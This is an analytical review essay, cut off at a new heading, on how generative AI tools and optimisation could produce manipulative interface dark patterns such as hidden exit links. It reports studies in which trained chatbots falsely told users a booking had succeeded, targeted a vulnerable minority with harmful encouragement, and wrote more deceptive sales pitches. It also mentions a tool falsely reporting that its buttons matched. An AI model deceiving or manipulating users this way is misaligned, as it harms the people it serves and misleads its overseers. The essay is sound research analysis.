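Dark patterns can also serve a business by collecting data or keeping accounts open. *When Designers Meet GenAI*, by Ye, Hu and colleagues, studied screens where this can happen, using Figma Make, Lovable and Vercel V0, which turn a written description into a working design. Sixteen professional designers in the United States wrote prompts for eight tasks, including a cookie banner, an account-deletion process and a newsletter unsubscribe page. The researchers ran each of the 127 prompts five times in each product.

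Dark patterns appeared at similar rates in all three products, in 64.4% of Figma Make's runs, 66.1% of Lovable's and 63.5% of V0's. These rates describe high-risk screens, because the researchers chose tasks in which earlier studies had repeatedly found dark patterns. But the designers wrote most of the prompts after an interview about dark patterns, so they had more reason than usual to avoid such patterns.

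The researchers also removed sentences from the prompts one at a time and ran the shortened versions in Figma Make. One designer had written "keep it clear, minimal, and easy to complete" for a sign-up page. The newsletter box was ticked in advance in two of five runs with that sentence and in every run without it. A few sentences had the opposite effect. When another designer asked for a hyperlink for unsubscribing, the tool produced a faint link beside a large button for staying subscribed. With so few runs, some of these differences may be due to chance. But the hyperlink case shows that it can be hard to establish that nobody asked for a dark pattern, since the designer had described one, apparently without recognising it.

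Review by professional designers was a weak safeguard against dark patterns. Figma Make produced them in 27 of the 33 tasks the designers completed. Even after the researchers explained the concept, 13 of the 17 designers found none in their own screens. When the researchers pointed out examples, six of these 13 disagreed and two accepted only some of them. Three of the five who agreed would still have kept the designs. One designer saw no need to worry about the experience of people who delete their accounts, because they would no longer be users.

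Some of the disagreement was reasonable. Ye and colleagues class repeated confirmations before account deletion as obstruction, while several designers defended them as protection against accidental deletion. The researchers also counted a four-page process for requesting a copy of one's data, partly because it added an identity check, which slows the request but can also stop a stranger from getting the data. The two people who labelled the screens agreed closely, so they applied the same rules consistently, but that does not settle whether a cautious deletion page belongs in the same class as a hidden "reject" button.

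### Did the models inherit these habits from the web?

The usual explanation is that models learned dark patterns from existing pages. Lin, in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, calls this the "inheritance of harm". A model learns to write web pages largely by predicting the text and code of pages that people have already made. If many banners on shopping sites carry a countdown, the model is likely to include one in the next banner it writes, and nothing in the prediction task marks it as a trick. More broadly, Shin, Gao and colleagues write in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* that generative AI often reproduces the dominant styles in its training data, though they consider it unclear how far this extends to web design.

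In the audit, models from four companies showed a broadly similar mix of strategies, and their dark patterns clustered in sales and membership components, where a shop has most to gain. The prompts may partly explain these results. Chen and colleagues told every model to make its component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website", and a model that followed this instruction well would copy real shops' dark patterns along with their layouts. The researchers did not ask for dark patterns, but every version of the prompt included this instruction.

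Simple copying also doesn't explain the shoe shop well, where 14 of the 20 opening pages were clean and the dark patterns appeared with the requests for more sales. This suggests that the models had learned which tactics go with which goals. They could have learned this from marketing advice as well as from the pages, since such advice is plentiful online and explains why scarcity or social proof works. ChatGPT's explanations closely resemble that advice. If the models did learn from it, filtering manipulative pages out of the training data would not be enough, because the advice would still teach a model which tactics to use when someone asks for more sign-ups.

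Training after the prediction stage may contribute too. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, Zinke-Wehlmann reviews the literature and draws on Carroll and colleagues to distinguish two causes of unintended manipulation: a model may imitate manipulative material in its training data, or its training objective may favour manipulation. For example, if people who rate web pages prefer bright, prominent buttons, a model trained on their ratings may produce such buttons more often than they appear on the web. The studies of generated pages cannot separate these causes because they tested only finished products.

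A few dark patterns seem to have come from ordinary faults. One designer in Ye and colleagues' study told Lovable to use the same colour for both buttons on a cookie banner. It made "Accept" bright blue and "Decline" white, then reported that they matched. The code did make both buttons blue in dark mode, but the page opened in light mode. In another case, Figma Make gave the "Decline" button white text and no background on a white page, so only "Accept and Continue" was visible. Both cases can be explained without reference to common web design habits or a sales target. Such faults may still favour the business more often than chance would if templates usually give the accept button a solid colour and leave the decline button plain.

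Researchers could test the inheritance hypothesis by training two small models on the same web pages, but leaving pages with known dark patterns out of one model's data. If the hypothesis is right, the model with the filtered data should have a lower default rate. Training a third model without the marketing advice as well would show how much that advice matters. Comparing a model before and after its training on human ratings would help isolate the effect of those ratings. An easier check would be to repeat Chen and colleagues' audit without the instruction to resemble a real shop.

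Researchers would also need a human baseline, such as a collection of human-made checkouts and cancellation forms similar to Google's PAGEN. Lin proposes an audit of 600 designs from three kinds of tool, using neutral, business-oriented, creative and openly manipulative prompts. The audit would show how the default rate varies between tools and requests, and grade the severity of each pattern, which existing studies do not. But it could not establish where the patterns came from, because it does not vary the training data or include human-made designs.

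### From developers' code to live screens

The default rates may not apply to interfaces that a model generates for a live user. In Gemini or ChatGPT, the person making the request is also the one who uses the interface. Somebody comparing air fryers is not asking the model to sell a particular one, so dark patterns could be less common than in a shop's interface. If a shop used a model to generate its checkout, its instructions would probably mention sales, and the audit's business condition would be the closer comparison. Krauß and colleagues raise the possibility that a site could send a model requests like their participants' for each visitor, but they did not build or test such a site.

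Which dark patterns can appear would also depend on how a system generates its screens. If it builds them from a component catalogue and the app controls the styling, most of the audit's 226 colour patterns could not occur, but the messages discouraging members from cancelling, which appeared in 47 components, still could.

In all of these studies, a developer or designer could in principle have corrected the page before any customer saw it, which is not possible when the page is generated at runtime. But the results from the 17 designers suggest that most would not have noticed the problem, and that some who did would have left it in place.

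## How could optimisation produce a dark pattern that no designer chose?

A model that occasionally draws a faint exit link does limited harm if such links turn up at random. It does more harm if the system around the model rewards them. Companies have long tested versions of a web page against each other and kept whichever sold more, and such a test can favour a trick that nobody recognised as one. With a model, new versions cost almost nothing to make, and nobody need look at the winner. The argument that this could spread manipulation has four premises:

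1. The model sometimes produces manipulative screens.
2. Some of these screens raise the optimisation target, such as the number of members who stay.
3. The system favours whatever raises the target.
4. Nothing in the target records whether users regret what they did.

If all four hold, manipulative screens become more common, although nobody picked them for being manipulative. Pandey (2026), in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, calls this "emergent ethical degradation" and gives the example of an interface that learns to delay its responses so that people pay for a faster service. The paper offers little evidence that this has happened. Some users in an online survey in India reported delays followed by prompts to upgrade, but overloaded servers would also explain those, so the argument rests on its premises.

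The audits of generated code support the first premise. Experiments with human-made screens support the second, though not for every tactic. The urgent messages that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested did not raise purchases, so a system that kept only the tactics that worked would drop them. An optimised page could therefore contain fewer dark patterns than the model's first draft and still do more harm, because the remaining ones would be effective.

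The third premise only describes optimisation, so the argument depends largely on the fourth. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, a target that includes only some of them, and limited resources that force trade-offs. It proves that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the target will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could still reduce it slightly to gain more of something the target includes, so it would not yet have settled.

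On a cancellation page, the missing attribute might be how easy it is to leave. If making the exit harder to find always kept a few more members, a system that optimised without limit would make it as hard to find as the software allowed. The theorem concerns the goals of whoever sets the target, but the same reasoning applies to user interests that the target omits. The reasoning does not apply if a clear exit keeps as many members as a hidden one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content feed, overall value rises at first and falls only later, so a short trial of an incomplete target can look like a success.

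### Fifty drafts of one page

Suppose an operator has a model draft 50 versions of its cancellation page, and 5% of the model's drafts are manipulative, say because the exit link is nearly invisible. Each draft has a 95% chance of being clean. If the drafts are independent, the chance that all 50 are clean is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one is manipulative is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92, or 92%

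If the manipulative version keeps more members than the other 49, the system selects it. Nobody has to know why it won.

The 5% rate is only an illustration. Annotators in Chen and colleagues' audit found dark patterns in 81.9% of cancellation forms, though many were milder than an invisible link. At that rate, two drafts would have a 97% chance of including at least one. But a model that answers the same request 50 times is likely to repeat itself. If the 50 drafts contained only ten distinct designs, the chance at a 5% rate would fall to 40%.

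The manipulative page also has to win the test. Suppose a clean page keeps 20% of the members who open it and a manipulative page keeps 40%. If the operator shows each version to 200 members, a manipulative page will almost certainly come first. With only 20 members per version, some clean pages will do well by luck, and a single manipulative page will beat all 49 others outright only a little over a third of the time. A small business might therefore avoid the problem by accident, but a service with thousands of cancellations a week would not.

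An honest design can also win. An offer of a cheaper plan might keep 45 of every 100 members because they want that plan. But the same offer with a faint exit link might keep 50, and if nothing penalises the faint link, a later round of drafts could bring it back.

At runtime, a system could repeat the selection for every member by drafting several pages and showing the one with the highest predicted retention. If the model produced a manipulative page 5% of the time and the predictor always ranked such pages highest, 23% of members would get a manipulative page with five drafts per visit, and 92% would with 50.

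### Training that shifts the odds

Selection leaves the model as it was, whereas reinforcement learning changes it. The model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one, and adjusts so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, which helps to keep the output fluent and varied. A number called β sets the strength of this penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result of such training has a simple form:

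new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is standard, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it for models trained either on human ratings or on results that software can check.

Suppose the model earns 1 point when a member stays and nothing when she leaves. A clean page then averages 0.2 points and a manipulative one 0.4. With β = 0.05, the difference of 0.2 divided by β is 4, and exp(4) is about 54.6, so training multiplies the odds of a manipulative page by about 54.6. Manipulative pages started at 5%, so their weight is now 0.05 × 54.6 = 2.73, against 0.95 for clean pages. Their share rises to 2.73 ÷ (2.73 + 0.95), or about 74%, without any instruction about exit links.

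The outcome depends heavily on β. The share would rise only to about 13% with β at 0.2, but to 99.9% with β at 0.02. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β at zero, the objective no longer refers to the original model. Korbak and colleagues show that the model then does best by producing only the output with the highest reward, which here would be whichever page kept the most members. A larger β slows the spread of manipulative pages, but it also holds back honest improvements, because the penalty applies to any departure from the original model.

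The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training only approximates. The first premise matters because, under the formula, a page with an old probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. If the component catalogue contains no faint link, training cannot make one common, though it could still favour manipulative wording.

### What happens when regret has a cost

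In the example, the manipulative page keeps an extra 20 members in every 100. Suppose all 20 wanted to leave and later regret staying. If the operator subtracts 1 point for each regretted stay, the manipulative page loses its entire advantage of 0.2 points per member, and its share stays at 5%. If the operator subtracts 1.5 points, the page falls 0.1 points per member behind the clean one, and training cuts its share to 0.7%. The penalty for a regretted stay therefore has to be larger than the reward for a stay to reverse the result.

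| Cost subtracted from the manipulative page's reward | Final share, β = 0.1 | Final share, β = 0.05 | Final share, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 28% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.04% |

A penalty that is too small only slows the spread of manipulative pages. An operator could easily set it too low by accident, because many people who regret staying never report it. If the operator subtracted 1.5 points per regretted stay but learned of only half of them, the manipulative page would still be 0.05 ahead, and with β = 0.05 its share would rise to 13%.

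Asking members at the right time is also difficult. If the operator asks as soon as a member has decided to stay, the page that persuaded her may also have influenced her answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem for shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. A customer who rates a chatbot immediately is predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. They had language models play the customers, and found that training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the customers' actual outcomes got worse.

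Their remedy is to collect the rating after the outcome. Since waiting for real outcomes is slow, they have another model simulate what happens after the purchase and show the rater the result first. They measured actual outcomes by giving −1 for a purchase that lacked a feature the customer required, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with cheaper products scoring higher. A cancellation page could use a similar scale, with a negative score when a member stays and then pays for months of a service she never opens. However, this evidence comes from conversations, and nobody appears to have tried the method on generated screens.

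### Selection, live learning and instructions

The two calculations correspond to different ways an operator might end up with the same page. When a system selects among finished designs, the manipulation depends on the scoring rule. If the operator replaces that rule, the model goes back to producing manipulative pages 5% of the time. An operator who keeps the rejected drafts can also compare them with the selected one.

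Learning from live behaviour is harder to undo, and it can continue without anyone's attention. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) describes feedback loops in which people's responses to an adaptive system change what it does next, with no further work by its developers. On a cancellation page, each member who gives up looking for the way to cancel would supply another example of success. The system could not distinguish her from a member who changed her mind, because both close the page and stay subscribed.

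A model can also produce a dark pattern by reasoning from an instruction such as "maximise retention", without any trials or feedback. If it has learned from marketing advice which tactics keep customers, it can use them on the first page it makes. The business instructions in Chen and colleagues' audit were nine rules of this kind, including "Maximize conversion rate", "Maximize users' time on site" and "Minimize shopping cart abandonment". All nine are ordinary business goals, and none mentions deception or how customers feel afterwards, yet the components made under them contained the most dark patterns.

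This route does not strictly involve selection, because nobody has measured whether the page works. The model may use tactics that are only reputed to work, such as false urgency. It is also unclear whether anyone chose the design. A model that recommends guilt as a way of keeping members has at least produced the words of a plan, even if it is doubtful that the model has intentions. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulation in chatbot conversations, distinguishes dark patterns that designers chose from manipulative outputs that emerge unintentionally from training. A page built on an explicit plan to exploit guilt does not clearly belong to either category.

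An operator can combine these routes. Suppose a retention instruction raises the share of manipulative drafts from 5% to 20%. With five drafts per visit, the chance that at least one is manipulative rises from 23% to 67%. If the operator instead trains the model under that instruction, with β = 0.05 and the same advantage of 0.2, the share of manipulative pages ends at 93%, compared with 74% without the instruction.

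### Would a longer view punish manipulation?

A business that tricks its customers may lose them later. If so, the fault lies in optimising for a short-term target, and an operator that measured revenue over several years would have no reason to hide the way to leave. *Focus on the Long-Term*, a paper from Google about its search advertisements, supports this view. It measured how people learn to ignore advertisements after seeing poor ones, and built a model that predicts this long-term effect from short-term data. It concluded that satisfying users also made business sense. Studies of this kind led Google to halve the number of search advertisements it showed on mobile phones.

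A large subscription experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) randomly varied the trial offers that 1.4 million readers saw at a European newspaper's paywall. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended automatically. Just after the trial, readers who had seen the auto-renewing offer spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed than readers who had seen the other offer. But 35% fewer of them had taken up any subscription during the trial period, and after about a year the newspaper's early advantage from auto-renewal had reversed. Over 20 months, auto-renewal reduced the total number of subscribers by 23%. Most people who were prone to forget to cancel knew this about themselves and avoided the offer.

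The experiment shows that exploiting inertia can drive customers away and that the business can easily miss the loss, although auto-renewal is not necessarily a dark pattern and people wrote these offers. Among readers who took the trial, the proportion who then paid for at least a month was 1,200% higher with auto-renewal. A system that learned only from those readers would rate auto-renewal as a great success. Data from a cancellation page has the same limitation, because everyone who opens the page has already subscribed. It cannot include people who never subscribed because a friend had struggled to cancel.

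A system that updated itself every week would have had about a year of data favouring auto-renewal before the trend reversed. An operator could wait longer before judging each design, but the system would then learn slowly, and the model might be producing quite different pages by the time the results arrived.

Making cancellation difficult may also raise revenue in the long run. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment-card records to study customers who had to actively renew their subscriptions because their card had been replaced. Cancellations rose sharply in the months when this happened. They estimate that obstacles to cancelling, whether inattention or effort, roughly double sellers' revenue on average if the number of people who join stays the same. But Miller and colleagues found that some readers don't join if they can see the renewal terms beforehand.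 A difficult cancellation page is less visible at that stage, so it probably deters fewer people.

Even a perfect measure of long-term revenue would not measure customers' regret. Someone who never notices a monthly charge looks like a loyal customer in the data. Optimising for long-term revenue therefore discourages manipulation only when customers notice it and respond.

Reputation and competition can discourage firms from making cancellation difficult, because customers can warn each other and a rival can advertise that it is easy to leave. Miller and colleagues suggest that businesses that credibly promise easy cancellation might end up with more subscribers and revenue. But competition can also favour difficult cancellation. A firm that earns more from people who fail to cancel can offer a lower introductory price, and customers comparing prices may choose it over an honest rival. Runtime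 generation could also make reputation a weaker check, because if each member sees a different page, one person's complaint may describe a screen that nobody else has seen.

### Who chose the target?

The claim that "no designer chose" the page is also questionable, because somebody chose what the system would maximise. *Beyond Our Behavior* (Greene and Shmueli, 2020) lists the decisions people make when they build a system that learns what to show users. They define the categories that describe a user and the actions the system can take. They choose the reward, typically something like clicks, viewing time or revenue, and set any limits on what the system may learn to do. For a generated cancellation page, they would also choose the number of drafts, the value of β and whether the model can change the size of the exit link.

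The objection is right about the system but only partly right about the page. Choosing to maximise retention is different from choosing a nearly invisible link, and a manager could make the first choice while expecting better offers and clearer reminders. How much this excuses the manager depends on what the manager could have foreseen. It is well known that a retention target can reward obstruction, so an operator who sets one and never looks at the resulting pages has a weak excuse. A small shop that rents a page generator with the target already built in has a stronger excuse. Pandey argues that responsibility becomes ambiguous in such systems because no single designer, engineer or organisation is clearly to blame. But several people can still share responsibility, however the law treats their intentions.

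The people who set targets can also include penalties. Greene and Shmueli cite a Facebook system that learned when to send people notifications. Its designers rewarded it for people's activity on Facebook but subtracted a penalty for each notification, to limit how many it sent. An operator could similarly subtract a penalty for each member who regretted staying, but it would have to find out which members did.

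## What has happened when systems were optimised for sales, clicks or approval?

Businesses were optimising web pages for sales long before models could write them, so there is plenty of evidence that optimisation changes interfaces, but much less that it makes them manipulative. Studies of interfaces have mostly measured purchases and sign-ups without checking for dark patterns. The studies that did look for deception trained models to write text or hold conversations.

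### Pages that people wrote and tests selected

Companies usually optimise a page with an A/B test, in which they show different versions to randomly chosen users and keep the one that does better. A large service may run dozens of these tests at once. In 2009 Douglas Bowman, formerly a leading designer at Google, complained that a team there was testing 41 shades of blue because it could not choose between two.

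A/B tests helped to produce dark patterns. "Growth hackers", who combined design, programming and marketing to win users, borrowed from research on how people make decisions. Research had shown that people follow crowds, but a designer still had to turn that finding into a message such as "7 people are looking at this hotel right now", or decide how long a false countdown should run to hurry customers without making them panic. Growth hackers could answer such questions with A/B tests, which took a few lines of code.

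Testing can also favour a design that misleads people, even if nobody intended it to. If a search engine shrinks the "Sponsored" label on its advertisements, clicks on them may rise because some people no longer notice the label. Google once changed its labels, making advertisements harder to tell from ordinary results, then reversed the change after a backlash. It is unclear whether a test prompted the change.

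In all of these tests, however, people wrote the competing versions, and whoever designed a false countdown knew it was false. The history shows that testing refined tricks designers had already chosen, but it is weaker evidence that tricks appear without anyone choosing them.

### Pages that an algorithm assembled

Sentient Technologies automated more of the process. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes its product Ascend, which online shops and other sites began using in September 2016. A designer lists the parts of a page that may change and the possible versions of each, such as three headlines or four button colours. Ascend first makes a set of pages that each differ from the current one in one way, and shows each to about 2,000 visitors. In each later round, it combines features of the successful pages,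 adds some random changes, tests the results and drops the worse half.

In late 2016 the company tried Ascend on a website that connects people with online courses. Designers picked nine elements of a search form, with two to nine versions of each, which made 381,024 possible pages. Over 60 days Ascend tested 111 of them in 599,008 visits. On the original page, which designers had already improved with ordinary testing tools, 5.61% of visitors took the action the site's owners wanted. In a separate A/B test, the best new page raised that rate by 43.5%. The top pages had bright backgrounds and buttons with labels such as "Get Started" or "Find my Program" instead of "Request Info".

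The study did not check whether the new pages misled anyone. Much of the gain looks innocent, since people cannot use a form they haven't noticed. The wording is harder to judge. "Get Started" is vaguer than "Request Info", which makes clear that visitors are asking for information. If someone pressed "Get Started" expecting a list of courses and got sales calls from a college, the test would still record a success.

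*Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, 2020) reports that Ascend, while optimising another sign-up form, produced neon colours and heavy lettering so often that the designers called it "the ugly widget generator". One of these designs did 45% better than the elegant original, and Miikkulainen thought a human designer would have been unlikely to make it. This is good evidence that optimisation can produce a page nobody would have chosen. But a garish form is not a dark pattern, because everyone can see what it is doing.

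Ascend, like a system with a component catalogue, could use only the options that designers had listed. Miikkulainen and colleagues complained that designers listed too few for the method to find its best solutions. A generative model can write the options itself. Ascend also ended with one or a few pages, which people could inspect before adopting them.

*PageLLM* (2025) has since used a language model for similar work, optimising whole pages of results on a shopping search engine. Its live test reached more than 10 million people in just over a week. The value of sales rose by 0.44%, and average purchases per user by 1.01%. Four of the five measures counted buying or clicking. The fifth, the rate of failed sessions, fell by 0.08%. A page that misled people into buying would have improved most of these figures, and none of them would have shown that people had been misled.

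Such tests may soon need no live visitors. In *Squoosh Bench*, Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) tested their company's model UX-1, which learned from records of people's browsing and simulates 1,000 shoppers for each version of a page. They gave it 318 past A/B tests without the results. In 84.0% of cases, UX-1 correctly predicted whether the original won, the new version won or neither clearly won, compared with 61.6% for the best general-purpose model. It predicted a win for the new version 126 times and was right 118 times. If it works as well on pages that a model has just generated, even a business with few customers could reliably tell when a manipulative version would win.

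### Generators trained on how people use their pages

The most direct evidence would come from a model that writes interfaces and learns from what people do with them. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two such models in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*. The models first built 200 imitation websites, and 24 people carried out set tasks on them, producing 355 usable screen recordings. The researchers used another model to list where users in the recordings became confused or met a fault, and a coding agent to repair the pages. They then trained the original models to write the repaired versions from the start.

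They tested the trained models on 14 new websites, using a software agent to attempt the tasks. It completed 90.8% of them on pages from one model, up from 83.7% before training, and 84.8% on pages from the other, up from 78.8%. Human judges slightly preferred the new pages too, though those differences could be due to chance.

This target is much closer to users' interests than sales are. If the task were to cancel a membership, a nearly invisible exit link would show up in the recordings as a fault to repair. But people can also complete a task on a page that contains a dark pattern, as when a traveller books a flight without noticing a pre-ticked insurance box. The researchers warn that training on feedback could reinforce undesirable behaviour or help somebody build deceptive interfaces, but they did not measure either.

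*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) also rewards a model for interfaces that lead to completed tasks. Its training examples include only runs that left a database in exactly the intended state, so a page that slipped insurance into a traveller's order would presumably not qualify, though one that shamed the traveller for refusing insurance might. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) instead predicts which designs a person will prefer, and people may well like a page that steers them.

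None of these studies trained a generator to raise sales, clicks or sign-ups, and none counted dark patterns before and after training. No published study appears to have done both, so the central gap in the evidence is the lack of a direct test of whether optimisation makes generated interfaces manipulative. The argument that optimisation could do this, by selecting whatever raises the target, relies on evidence from other systems.

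### Advertisements trained on clicks

Companies have already used commercial results to train models that write text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text. Many advertisers had run several wordings of the same advertisement with the same picture and audience. Meta used the results to train a second model to predict which of two wordings would get more clicks, then trained AdLlama with that model's scores as the reward.

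In early 2024, Meta ran a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers to compare AdLlama with an earlier model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, with roughly 3.3% of views leading to a click instead of 3.1%. They also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, which Meta took as a sign that they liked the suggestions.

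The published results cover clicks, views and the number of advertisements, but not whether the new wording was accurate, whether more people bought anything or whether readers were glad they had clicked. Meta would have preferred to optimise for purchases but found them too rare to give a clear signal. The researchers mention creativity, advertisers' instructions and variety among the limitations, but not truthfulness.

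They did correct one side effect: the model tended to write text that was too long, so they subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. Exaggerated claims are harder to spot than excess length, which can be counted, and if they attract clicks, nobody optimising for the reward has a reason to look for them.

AdLlama learned from past data in a single round, and advertisers had to approve each wording before anyone saw it. No one would approve a generated interface before it reached the user. AdLlama could change only the words of an advertisement, and readers already expect advertisements to be persuasive.

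### Sales pitches and the measurement of deception

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured both persuasion and deception. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two pitches for each product. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers, each with a short biography, who commented on the pitches and chose one.

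The researchers used two training methods. With "rejection fine-tuning", the model learned to imitate whichever pitch most customers had chosen. With "text feedback", the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked pitches written before and after training for signs of deception.

El and Zou's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. It gives similar pairs of figures for votes and social media engagement. Some of these pairs combine results from different models or training methods:

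| Reported result | Source of the gain | Source of the rise in harm | Share of messages flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| 4.9% more votes, 12.5% more populist rhetoric | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% to 30.01% |
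| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% to 4.79% |
| 7.5% more engagement, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful acts | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | 1.60% to 1.86% |

The model with the 6.3% gain in sales had 5.7% more deceptive pitches. Each simulated customer had to buy one of two products, so the sales gain measures how often customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's. They chose it 56.3% of the time, 6.3 percentage points above the 50% expected if the pitches were equally good.

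The rise in deceptive marketing is small in absolute terms. Across 1,024 products, an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more pitches. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and flagged the same share before and after training in two of those rounds, so the whole increase comes from the other round.

A second experiment, in which El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, gives better evidence. Text feedback raised Llama's rate of deceptive pitches from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every round of checks after training found a higher rate than any round before it. But deception and sales did not reliably rise together. With the same profiles, text feedback increased Qwen's sales slightly more than Llama's but barely changed Qwen's rate of deception. With the biographies, rejection fine-tuning increased Qwen's deceptive pitches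 by 57.1% but barely increased its sales.

The results for politics and social media were also mixed. With the first audience, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback. With the second audience, political disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell slightly.

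The results depend heavily on the questions that El and Zou asked GPT-4o. For sales, they asked whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. This is an odd way to look for false claims, because a pitch can invent a feature without doing any of those things. For disinformation, they asked whether a message contained numbers that were not in its source. This can identify a post that changes "at least 78" deaths to 80, as one did, but not false statements without numbers. For populism, they looked for phrases such as "take back", which need not be deceptive.

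El and Zou compared the sales checker with human judgements on 20 pitches, and the two agreed on 18. The checker passed all ten honest pitches, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rely on when the rates are so low. If the checker wrongly flagged even one honest pitch in a hundred, it would raise about ten false alarms among 1,024 pitches, which makes a difference of three hard to interpret.

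The prompts told the models to be truthful throughout. The sales prompt, for example, asked for a pitch "staying true to the provided description". One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The instruction to be truthful may still have reduced the number of false claims, but El and Zou did not compare these models with ones trained without it.

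Real people responded to the trained model's product descriptions much as the simulated customers had. Thirty-eight participants compared descriptions from the original and trained versions of Llama, and chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The researchers did not test whether false claims explained this preference. No customer, real or simulated, received a product, so none could regret a purchase, return it or warn others.

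The experiment gives some reason to expect that a model rewarded for sales will sometimes invent claims on a generated page, but it provides little evidence about layout. A nearly invisible exit link contains no false statement, so a checker like El and Zou's would probably not flag it.

### Sales training with limits

Other experiments suggest that deception is not inevitable. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models in simulated dialogues. After 50 training steps, rewards that favoured the business raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Fifty steps may be too few to show what a long commercial training run would do.

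*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales chatbot made by Tannenbaum's company. Javo was trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of its training favoured replies that came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated wish to buy over replies that came before the customer stalled or left. Between May and September 2026, the company put Javo on 100 live websites and randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, another chatbot or no chatbot. Revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot. Returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits the company had set in advance.

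Besides being instructed to be truthful, Javo was trained on 34,000 examples of rules such as never offering a discount that the shop did not have, and a filter checked prices and policies against the shop's data before customers saw them. These limits may explain why the results look better than El and Zou's, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The study's measures would also miss a customer who bought something unnecessary and kept it. People designed the chat window, so Javo could not make a button hard to find.

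### Training for approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines chatbots optimised for users' approval instead of their money. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the ones these users approved of, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

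In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with a personal problem and approved of replies that supported what they wanted to do. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging violence, theft and drug use. In another, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. They tended to disapprove when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead.

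The researchers then had only a minority of the users with personal problems reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions did not have to call anyone gullible for this to happen.

Averages can easily hide this kind of harm. In the 2% experiment, the chatbot scored the same as before training on standard tests for toxic language and flattery. An operator of generated interfaces who looked only at average complaints could miss a page that misled one customer in fifty. The comparison is limited because the users were simulated and the chatbot received a written description of each one, while a page generator would have to find similar clues in account data. The researchers argue that the result matters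 as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, but they had no data on how many would.

They also tried to prevent the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot then more often discouraged users from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

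The booking setting is the closest of these to an interface, because a user who presses a button sees only what the screen shows. If a generated page falsely confirmed a member's cancellation, she would probably be satisfied until the next bill. Software could prevent this by taking the confirmation directly from the billing system, but the page could still display "Do you really want to lose your discount?" just before the last button.

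## Does fitting the interface to each user make manipulation stronger?

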